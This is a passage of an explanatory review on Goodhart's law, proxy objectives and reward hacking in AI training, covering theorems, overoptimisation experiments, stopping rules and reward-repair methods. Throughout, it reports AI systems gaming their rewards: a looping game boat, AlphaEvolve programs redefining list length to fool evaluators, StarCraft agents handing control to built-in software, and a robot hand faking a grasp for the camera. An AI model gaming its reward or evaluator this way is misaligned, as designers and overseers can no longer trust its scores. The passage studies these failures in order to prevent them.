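Neth also argues that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every true objective that has a floor. Every feasible state is at or above the floor, so the set of feasible states at least that good includes all of them, and it extends without limit towards lower *x* and *y*. Neth illustrates this by passing *x* + *y* through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−(*x*+*y*)), which maps any number to between 0 and 1. States keep the same order from best to worst, and the optimiser moves to the same corner as before. From (3, 3), the true objective still falls, from 0.998 to 0.986. But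 compactness no longer holds, so Theorem 2 can't guarantee unlimited loss. Since the proxy fails with or without the sigmoid, compactness can't be the reason it fails in both cases.

He proposes two conditions in its place. One, *Minimal Balance*, requires every attainable state with the highest possible true objective to have at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. By Theorem 1, optimisation ends with every omitted attribute at its minimum, so it can't end in one of these states. This is a loss on the stricter measure, though the designer may still be better off than she was at first. Minimal Balance holds from both (2, 2) and (3, 3).

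*Actual Balance* is a condition that depends on the starting state. It holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every attainable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. It holds from (3, 3), because the present state is worth 6 and the best state with no *y* is worth 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2). When it holds, Theorem 1 implies that an optimiser that settles on a final state leaves the designer worse off than if it had done nothing.

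The same test explains the results for the recommendation system. The best attainable state with no well-being is worth 17.3, less than the starting value of 18, so no proxy that omits *D* can end above the starting value, whatever else it includes.

Actual Balance improves on compactness because it requires only a ranking of states, with no numbers attached, and allows for a limit on how bad things can get. But it assumes most of what a critic of proxies wants to show. Once someone grants that every state without well-being is worse than the present, Theorem 1 adds little. Neth defends the assumption with examples. A university department that counts publications may gain something from a small drop in the significance of each paper, but he finds it plausible that no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing significance altogether. This is convincing for a department that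 already does good work, but less so for one whose papers are insignificant to begin with.

### When the agent partly shares the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser responds only to the proxy, whereas Wang and Huang's agent also gives some weight to the true objective. In Wang and Huang's model, the agent always puts some effort into an omitted quality if the first small amount of effort is productive enough. Otherwise, it may put in none.

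Their model applies directly to the recommendation system, because spending 100 units of effort with square-root returns puts the same limit on the sum of the squares. When λ, the weight on the evaluation, is 0.5, the system settles at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), with a true value of 19, which is one point below the best but still better than the original ranking. The true value falls to 15.5 when λ is 0.9, and the system breaks even with the original ranking when λ is about 0.65. Even partial concern for what the proxy omits can therefore turn a loss into a gain, without anyone adding a term to the proxy.

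### When the decline starts

Theorems 1 and 2 describe where optimisation ends but not how long it takes to get there. The model's time variable is not tied to days or training steps. Neth states that the results concern the long run, and that any claim about speed would need further assumptions about how the optimiser moves.

The path the optimiser takes can change how soon the true objective falls below its starting value of 18, even when the proxy and the final state stay the same. In the table above, the recommendation system took equally from diversity and well-being, and the true objective fell below 18 when *A* and *B* reached 6.68. If it takes from well-being first and leaves diversity alone, the true objective peaks at 19.9 and falls below 18 when *A* and *B* reach 5.63. A wasteful optimiser could begin by destroying all the well-being and raising revenue by 0.1. The proxy would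 rise from 6 to 6.1, while the true objective would fall from 18 to 12.1.

Stronger assumptions limit the shape the curve can take. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a family of ways to choose outputs, indexed by how strongly each one optimises the proxy. Under fairly general conditions on that family, the average true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger, which the paper calls the "hacking threshold". So if the average true reward has risen and then begun to fall, optimising the same proxy harder won't raise it again. The theorem doesn't locate the threshold, and it allows curves with no turning point, including ones that fall from the beginning.

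Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, link the turn to the AI system's capability. They study objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the system achieved them. In their model the true reward always lies between −1 and 1, so the argument doesn't depend on unlimited losses. They compare a system that has no knowledge of its environment with one that has detailed knowledge and pursues the wrong objective. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce images that score highly.

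Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective of this kind produces catastrophic results. To avoid this through the objective alone, the designer would have to convey an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount gives valuable results, much as stopping the recommendation system at (5, 5, 5, 5) would have.

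The designer can stop at the turning point only if she knows she has reached it. To find it in a real system, researchers have to measure the true objective, or something closer to it than the proxy, during optimisation.

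## Which forms of Goodhart's law can an added term cure?

In the recommendation example, the damage came from attributes that the proxy left out or weighted wrongly. A proxy can also fail when it includes every relevant variable, because its measurements are noisy or because a relation that held in ordinary conditions breaks down in extreme ones. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Adding a term to the proxy can fully repair some extremal failures and reduce regressional ones, but it usually does little about causal and adversarial failures.

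### The four variants

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. Suppose a college admits the applicants with the highest exam marks, and each mark is the applicant's ability plus luck on the day. The top scorers are abler than average but also luckier, so their ability falls short of what their marks suggest. If ability and luck are independent and normally distributed, someone who scores *m* points above the average has an expected ability above the average of

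> *m* × Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(luck))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. When the two variances are equal, half of a high scorer's lead is luck. An exam in a new subject wouldn't remove the luck from the old one. A second sitting of the same exam would help, because averaging two marks halves the variance of the luck and raises the fraction from a half to two-thirds. Ten sittings raise it to 91%, but no number of sittings raises it to 100%, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that the effect "cannot be avoided" with an inexact measure. Sometimes part of the noise has a cause that somebody can measure, such as a cold exam hall, and then a term for the hall removes that part. The shortfall is also fairly harmless here. A higher mark always means a higher expected ability, so the college will be disappointed by its strictest choices but won't do worse by being strict.

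*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation reaches conditions unlike those in which the designer observed the relation between proxy and goal. Suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length *L*, in hundreds of words, and equals 10*L* − *L*². A designer who has seen only answers of up to a hundred words rewards 10*L*, which is within one point of the true quality for those answers. An optimiser that can write up to 2,000 words will write all 2,000, for a proxy score of 200 and a quality of −200. The proxy includes the only variable that matters, but its formula is too simple, and adding −*L*² repairs it completely. The designer had little reason to add that term after seeing only short answers, but the first 2,000-word answer makes the fault obvious, so a round of revision suits this case well.

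A correction is harder when the relation between the proxy and the goal changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed and height, whose relation changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Measurements taken near the ground, however many, give no basis for a correction higher up.

*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone acts on a measure, or on something connected with it, and the action changes the relation between the measure and the goal. For example, a teacher can raise her pupils' marks by altering them, without teaching the pupils anything. Adding a second measure of learning leaves the altered marks in the total, so the designer has to remove them, as with the earlier proxy that only correlated with the goal. An added term does help if the designer understands the effect of her own action. In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples,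 a planner uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, but many windmills in one area slow the wind, and the planner can add this effect to the model.

*Adversarial Goodhart* involves another agent with its own goals. The standard example is a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. To exclude farmed snakes, the authorities would have needed a way to tell them from wild ones, and the breeders would have had every reason to hide the difference. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this case, the agent finds and changes some cause of the measure that the regulator couldn't observe or that had never varied before. If the regulator adds a term to correct for that cause, the agent can look for another.

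An omitted cause can produce more than one of these effects. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, it makes regressional Goodhart worse if it varies as the designer expected the noise to vary, and it produces extremal Goodhart if it varies differently.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Finding the turning point from human judgements would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and Gao and colleagues used most of those choices to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

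They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and they keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself. They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the resulting policy had moved from the starting policy, using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. For best-of-*n* it is approximately log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

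With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores:

> Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d* × (α − β*d*)
>
> Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

*R* is the average gold score, set to zero for the starting policy and measured in standard deviations. The coefficient α describes how quickly the score rises with distance, and β how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Each formula has its own α and β, which also depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1). Its formula doesn't hold very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

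With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when choosing the best of 147 answers, then falls to 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they already had.

The proxies received the same text as the gold model, so hidden variables can't explain the fall. Normally distributed, independent noise can't explain it either, because under the exam-mark formula a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. They compare this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted attributes,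 since a small model may fail to use a feature in its input. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which fits that explanation.

The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and gold models, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

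More training data improved the gold scores, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

> √min(log *M*, *K*)

The smaller of log *M* and *K* limits the gain. Once *K* is well above log *M*, moving further from the starting policy brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. For a learned reward model, collecting comparisons is the equivalent of adding terms, and by this formula it increases the gain slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log *M*, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by 40%.

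Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy under best-of-*n*, √log *M* accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, but plain log *M* accounted for 99.0%. √*M* and *M* fitted much worse. The experiments are good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root in the formula. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of people.

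### When the error has a heavy tail

Noise can do more damage if it is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns. Other distributions are *light-tailed*. Suppose the proxy is the true value plus an independent error, and someone accepts only options whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold. If both the true value and the error are normally distributed, an option that passes most likely has a fairly high true value and a fairly high error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, it most likely has a very large error and an ordinary true value.

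Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the accepted options back to the average of all options. They also prove that when the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit. "Catastrophic" here means that selection achieves nothing, a much milder outcome than the unlimited losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

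Selecting hard on a proxy can backfire even when the proxy correlates highly with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As selection narrows to a smaller top fraction by proxy score, the average value of the goal first rises and then falls. If the correlation is ρ, they suggest that selecting a fraction smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. By this estimate, a correlation of 0.99 justifies selecting the top 14% but no fewer, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

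Adding a term for a missing variable doesn't make the tail of the remaining error lighter. It can make the tail heavier, because a sum of independent errors is heavy-tailed if any one of them is. A designer who adds a valuable variable whose measurement error is heavy-tailed may therefore make strong optimisation less useful than before. Putting an upper and lower limit on the proxy removes the tail, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a limit can itself misrepresent the goal. For example, a share-trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

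### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers who use RLHF usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, to keep the policy close to where it started. Kwa and colleagues show that when the proxy reward's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence close to zero, yet have a true value no better than the starting policy's.

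Suppose the policy answers as before, except that it occasionally gives an answer with an error above some size *t*, just often enough to raise the average proxy reward by at least about 10. Suppose also that the starting policy makes an error above *t* with probability 1/*t*³ in the heavy-tailed case and *e*^(−*t*) in the light-tailed case.

| Error size *t* | Share of answers with such an error | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
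|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can make the errors larger and rarer until the penalty almost disappears. This doesn't work with a light tail, because huge errors are so improbable at the start that the policy always has to move about as far as choosing the best of 60,000 answers would move it.

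The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training would find them. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. One, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. They then searched for strings of text that would receive extreme scores. Producing the best one in 1% of answers would have required more than 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Strictly speaking, a model that accepts only finitely many inputs can't have a heavy tail, though its scores can behave as if they had one over the range that matters.

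The reassuring theorem for light-tailed error makes the less realistic assumption that the error is independent of the true value. If that assumption held, and the reward models Gao and colleagues used were also light-tailed, their gold scores shouldn't have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad.

They also describe a case in which dependence does harm even though the error averages zero at every true value. True values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for options whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from options in the middle range, so the average true value can't exceed 1, however strict the selection. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 for every option,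 the average would rise without limit. So making the proxy perfect for the best options makes strong selection much less useful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has the same average and variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest. Strong enough selection then makes the expected value of the goal infinitely negative.

### Stopping early

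A designer can also leave the proxy alone and optimise it less. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked this way in their experiments. With the penalty, the gold score levelled off sooner but was the same at any given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) propose a rule for when to stop training. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes it a point in a space with many dimensions. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rise at first. Whenever the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and move along it,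 and the new direction may lower the true reward.

The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training stops when

> proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × (the fastest possible rate of gain)

With a limit of 30 degrees, this means stopping when the proxy rises at less than half the fastest rate, and with a limit of 10 degrees, at less than 17% of that rate. Beyond that point, at least one reward function within the permitted angle would start to fall.

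Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With it, the true reward never fell after rising, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of world. The rule guards against the worst permitted reward function, even though the reward under most of the others would have kept rising. It suits tasks where a decline would be much worse than a missed gain. It fails if the real angle is larger than θ, and estimating the angle requires some knowledge of the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that a designer could use the stopping point as a signal to collect more information about the true reward and refine the proxy, an idea they explored only briefly.

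### Staying close to known behaviour

According to Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, designers choose a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary behaviour, called the base policy. In ordinary traffic, for instance, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. When the researchers trained simulated self-driving cars to raise the average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads, so that traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone else waited. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation seen in ordinary traffic did not cover it.

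Let *r* be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

> true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations under it. χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, another measure of how far the new policy has moved. It averages how many times as often the new policy does each thing as the base policy did, then subtracts one. If the expression in brackets is positive, the true reward has risen. With a correlation of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, the proxy must rise by more than 0.44 standard deviations to guarantee a rise in the true reward.

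The KL divergence averages the logarithms of the same ratios, so it is much less sensitive to behaviour that was once extremely rare. In the heavy-tailed example above, producing an error of 1,000 in 1% of answers gives a KL divergence of 0.15 and a χ² of about 100,000. At a correlation of 0.9, this χ² makes the term subtracted in the brackets about 138 standard deviations, far more than the proxy gains.

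Laidlaw and colleagues compare which situations each policy reaches as well as which actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost identical to the base policy action by action, yet the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. A chatbot giving a single reply has no later steps, so comparing actions alone is equivalent to comparing both.

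They trained policies in several simulations and measured the true reward, where higher is better:

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
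| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Optimising the proxy alone was much worse than the base policy in every column, and either penalty prevented most of the damage. The χ² penalty did clearly better for glucose, but its advantage for the chatbot was smaller than the variation between training runs. The figures somewhat overstate how well both methods would do in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer without access to that reward couldn't identify. The theorem also applies only to policies limited to actions the base policy had some chance of taking, so the method depends on having a reasonably good base policy.

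The proxy in the pandemic simulation left out the political damage from lockdown decisions. The best penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tried there closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. But for traffic and glucose, the χ² penalty closed more than four-fifths of the corresponding gap.

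## How do designers find a missing term and add it?

Someone has to notice that the objective is missing a term, such as the political cost of lockdowns in the pandemic simulation, and add it, because keeping a policy close to known behaviour doesn't supply the term. Most designers do this by hand, one round of revision at a time.

### Trial and error

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reported how researchers who had trained driving software arrived at their reward functions. The researchers behind eight publications described their process, and all eight had used trial and error. They began with a weighted sum of a few quantities, then adjusted the weights or changed the quantities until the software drove acceptably. Based only on informal conversations, the paper suggested that the practice was widespread in other fields too. It identified no research on the consequences.

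*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) names two dangers in its subtitle, overfitting and invalid task specifications. A designer who keeps adjusting a reward until one training algorithm performs well may overfit the reward, so that it suits only that algorithm. A task specification is invalid if the behaviour that scores best isn't what the designer wanted.

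Designers can easily write an invalid specification by judging each reward separately and forgetting that the algorithm adds them up. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including a well-known one about the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, which seems a reasonable way to encourage progress, but the targets reappear. The trained boat learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

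Other researchers could help find such faults if they could see the whole specification. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* closely examined ten driving papers, and only one of them fully described its reward function, the rules for ending a trial, the length of a time step and how heavily later rewards were discounted.

### How mathematicians found loopholes in their own scores

A more recent study followed people through many rounds of revision. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to improve a computer program through repeated changes. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that scores every new version. The evaluation function is the proxy, and AlphaEvolve can't edit it.

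In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments on problems they chose, and some published papers on their results. The researchers interviewed the mathematicians and analysed their messages and experiment records.

Reward hacking was common, and protecting the evaluation function from edits didn't prevent it. In one experiment, a program defined its own type of list and changed how the list's length was computed, so an evaluation function that measured the length would have received whatever number the program supplied.

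The system offered two checks before a run began. A critique agent, a language model with instructions based on hacks the development team had already seen, read the set-up and pointed out likely loopholes. A test stage then ran the code briefly and displayed the scores and pictures of the program's output. Bäuerle and colleagues, who work for the company that makes AlphaEvolve, judged the critique agent effective at identifying common hacks, but they didn't report how many it caught or missed. They acknowledge that they have limited evidence that their simpler tools work.

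Many hacks still appeared during the runs. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Programs could exceed a thousand lines, so users rarely found a hack by reading code. They looked at the score chart and at the mathematical objects the program had constructed, including pictures of them. If the gains were no bigger than rounding errors, the program probably hadn't made real progress. Users then stopped the run, changed the set-up and started again. One participant's record shows a series of short runs on a single problem, followed by runs of several days once the set-up had improved.

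The edits also caused new problems. One participant complained that when asked to update a function, the assistant sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code. Others had so many slightly different experiments that they couldn't remember how they differed, which makes it hard to know whether an old patch is still in place.

Conditions were unusually favourable for revision because a computer can often check a mathematical construction and the participants had no strict limits on computing. Designers who have to pay for each run of several days will get fewer rounds, and the results of a hospital policy are harder to check.

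Designers can also check whether a reward ranks behaviours as a person would. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of this agreement, but warns that the measure may mislead designers if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what she believes.

### Faults in the reward and faults in the environment

A designer who sees bad behaviour has to decide what to repair. Dharna and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward, which rewards the wrong thing, from a flawed environment, which lets an agent earn a sensible reward in an unintended way. They illustrate both with a benchmark based on the computer game StarCraft II, in which separate learning agents control the soldiers of one army.

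The benchmark's designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units. Some units have shields that recover over time, and the reward did not subtract what they regained, so the agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and attack again. A reward for net damage would have removed this incentive.

In other experiments on the same benchmark, the researchers left out these rewards for damage. The agents' reward rose during training, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had left the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in software then took over and fought quite well. The reward still reflected what the researchers wanted, so they changed the environment's boundary rules to keep the built-in software from intervening.

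Dharna and colleagues say the second exploit appeared after a patch for the first. But Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, says it appeared in the first experiments, which lacked the extra rewards that the shield exploit depended on. The two cases are therefore better evidence of separate faults than of a patch for one fault causing another.

The researchers could instead have penalised the agents whenever the built-in software took over, and Dharna and colleagues say they would then have classified the case as a fault in the reward. The distinction therefore depends partly on which repair the designer chooses. Researchers used both kinds of repair in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The playing area had no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it for ever. The researchers put walls around the area and also penalised players for how far they went outside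 it.

Sometimes designers need to fix how people inspect the behaviour. In another account, people compared video clips of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added visual cues to help people judge depth. Asking the same people for more judgements of the original view might have rewarded the trick again.

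### Penalties, constraints, weights and learned corrections

A penalty lowers the score for a behaviour without forbidding it, so the designer has to choose how large the penalty should be. One AlphaEvolve user wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional equivalent of flat planes) as possible. Counting hyperplanes gave the search little guidance, because a solution could get much closer to using one fewer without any change in its score. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested allowing solutions that missed some edges, with a fairly high penalty for each miss.

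Suppose the search minimises

> number of hyperplanes + *p* × number of edges missed

Suppose also that six hyperplanes can slice every edge, while five miss three edges. With *p* at 0.2, the incomplete solution scores 5.6 and beats the complete one, which scores 6. With *p* at 0.5, it scores 6.5 and loses. Any *p* above 1 is safe in this problem, because one extra hyperplane can always slice one missed edge. Few designers have such a clear argument for the size of a penalty. If the penalty is too low, the best-scoring solution can still have the fault that the penalty was meant to prevent. A penalty that is too high may lead the optimiser to give up something useful, as when a car with an enormous penalty for coming near other vehicles scores best by staying parked. The user also warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them, so progress on the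 penalised score might not lead to a complete solution.

A hard constraint rules behaviour out, so the designer doesn't have to decide how large a penalty to give it. But agents can get around a faulty constraint. In the hide-and-seek game, hiders later learned to force ramps through the new walls by pushing them into a corner at an angle, which put the ramps out of the seekers' reach. A constraint can also exclude behaviour that the designer has never considered. Simulations of walking robots usually end a trial if the robot's body drops below a certain height. Researchers looking for varied ways of moving removed this rule, and their robot fell over and propelled itself along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. They had thought that moving without foot contact was impossible. This way of moving is a loophole if the designer wants walking, but a useful discovery if any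 kind of movement will do.

Changing a weight adjusts how much an existing term counts, and moving a threshold can have a similar effect. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. The agent stayed near some animated water and flowers because their movements kept producing slightly new screens. Whidden raised the amount of difference that counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. But a threshold applies everywhere, so one high enough to ignore every animation might also ignore a new room that resembles an old one. Designers therefore need to recheck the situations that worked before, as He and Dragan's car designer does when she chooses weights for her enlarged set of traffic situations.

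All three methods require the designer to express the fault in terms the program can measure. When she can recognise bad behaviour but can't write a formula for it, she can train a neural network on examples to learn a correction. She keeps the existing reward and adds the correction to it, whereas developers who retrain a reward model replace the whole reward. But the network may learn the wrong pattern from the examples, and its correction is harder to check than a line of code.

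### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, turn the learned correction into a repeatable procedure called *Preference-Based Reward Repair*, or PBRR. The designer supplies a proxy and a *reference policy* for comparison, such as an older system or an imitation of a few human demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

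1. Train a policy on the current reward function, which in the first round is the original proxy.
2. Run the trained policy and the reference policy several times each.
3. Pair each run of one policy with each run of the other, and ask a person which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit a correction *g* to all the answers collected so far, and use the proxy plus *g* as the reward for the next round.

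The correction is a neural network that assigns a positive or negative amount to each step of a run. PBRR refits it from scratch in every round and always adds it to the original proxy.

The person judges whole runs, so the method has to infer which steps made one run worse. It assumes that if the two runs have total rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂, the probability that the person prefers the first is

> 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*R*₁ − *R*₂))

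A lead of 2.2 gives a probability of 90%. Many different corrections could fit the same answers, and PBRR chooses among them by minimising a loss with three parts:

> *L*(pref) + λ₁*L*⁺ + λ₂*L*⁻

*L*(pref) measures how badly the corrected reward predicts the person's answers. *L*⁺ averages the squared corrections to both runs in the pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly, so it discourages changes where the proxy and the person agree. *L*⁻ averages the squared correction to only the preferred run in the pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, so it discourages raising that run's reward but leaves the method free to lower the other run's. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of these two restraints.

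If the proxy gives 10 points to a bad run and 4 to a good one, the correction could put the good run 2 points ahead by adding 8 to it or by subtracting 8 from the bad one. Adding 8 contributes 64 to *L*⁻ for that pair, while subtracting 8 contributes nothing. Penalizing additions suits proxies that reward bad behaviour too generously, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say is the fault in most known examples of reward hacking. λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so that the person's answers can override the restraints if a proxy has the opposite fault.

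One test shows why the restraints matter. A robot in a grid has to water tomatoes by visiting them. The proxy also rewards it for standing on a sprinkler square, which makes the tomatoes look watered when they are dry. The reference policy waters only three tomatoes, but that is better than standing on the sprinkler. Without the two restraints, the correction gave high rewards to whatever the reference policy did, so the robot copied it and neglected the other tomatoes. If the correction instead lowers the sprinkler's reward, the robot still has a reason to visit every tomato.

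The choice of reference policy also matters. An earlier method compared only runs of the policy trained on the current reward. Those runs all headed for the sprinkler, and the better ones passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction therefore raised the reward around that route, and the robot still didn't explore the top half of the grid in later rounds.

### Results on the benchmark

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the tomato task and on the traffic, glucose and pandemic simulations that Laidlaw and colleagues had used. They compared it with methods that learn a reward from scratch and methods that start from the proxy.

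| Task | Fault in the proxy | Preferences per round | Total after two rounds | PBRR's true reward after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Rewards standing on the sprinkler | 361 | 722 | Highest |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | 361 | 722 | Level with learning from scratch |
| Glucose | Counts the cost of treatment instead of health | 1,521 | 3,042 | Highest |
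| Pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 | 12,482 | Highest |

After further rounds, PBRR matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, and it always beat the reference policy. It did better than an alternative that kept the original proxy and penalised the policy for moving away from the reference policy, even though the researchers used the true reward to choose the best version of that penalty, an advantage PBRR didn't have. In the pandemic simulation, they used the same reference policy as Laidlaw and colleagues, whose penalty had closed only a small part of the gap. This is good evidence that repairing a proxy can achieve more than restraining the policy that optimises it. The results held up fairly well when the researchers repeated the main comparison with more random starting points. PBRR was significantly better than every competing learning method in at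 least one round on every task except traffic, and none of those methods was significantly better than PBRR after the first round of preferences.

A program, not people, supplied the preferences by comparing the true rewards of the two runs and adding some random error. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting so many judgements from experts would have cost too much, and anyone who wants to use the method faces the same problem. The preferences require fewer runs than their number suggests, because 19 runs of each policy produce all 361 pairs. But the pandemic task has 6,241 pairs, from 79 runs of each policy, and a person may not judge them as consistently as the program did. On the tomato task, performance fell when the researchers doubled the random error, which reduced the program's accuracy, for example from 90% to 75% on a given pair.

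PBRR also needs a proxy with some useful content. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the tomato proxy with a random neural network, PBRR didn't reach near-optimal performance. Replacing the reference policy with a random one made little difference.

### What the guarantee covers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 applies when two successive rounds produce the same policy. It states that this policy's expected true reward, written *J*, is then at least as high as the reference policy's:

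> *J*(repaired policy) ≥ *J*(reference policy)

The proof makes six assumptions:

- The restraints λ₁ and λ₂ eventually shrink to zero.
- The person makes no errors and always prefers the run with less *regret*, meaning the total amount by which its actions fall short of the best available ones. The method fits the correction using the same rule.
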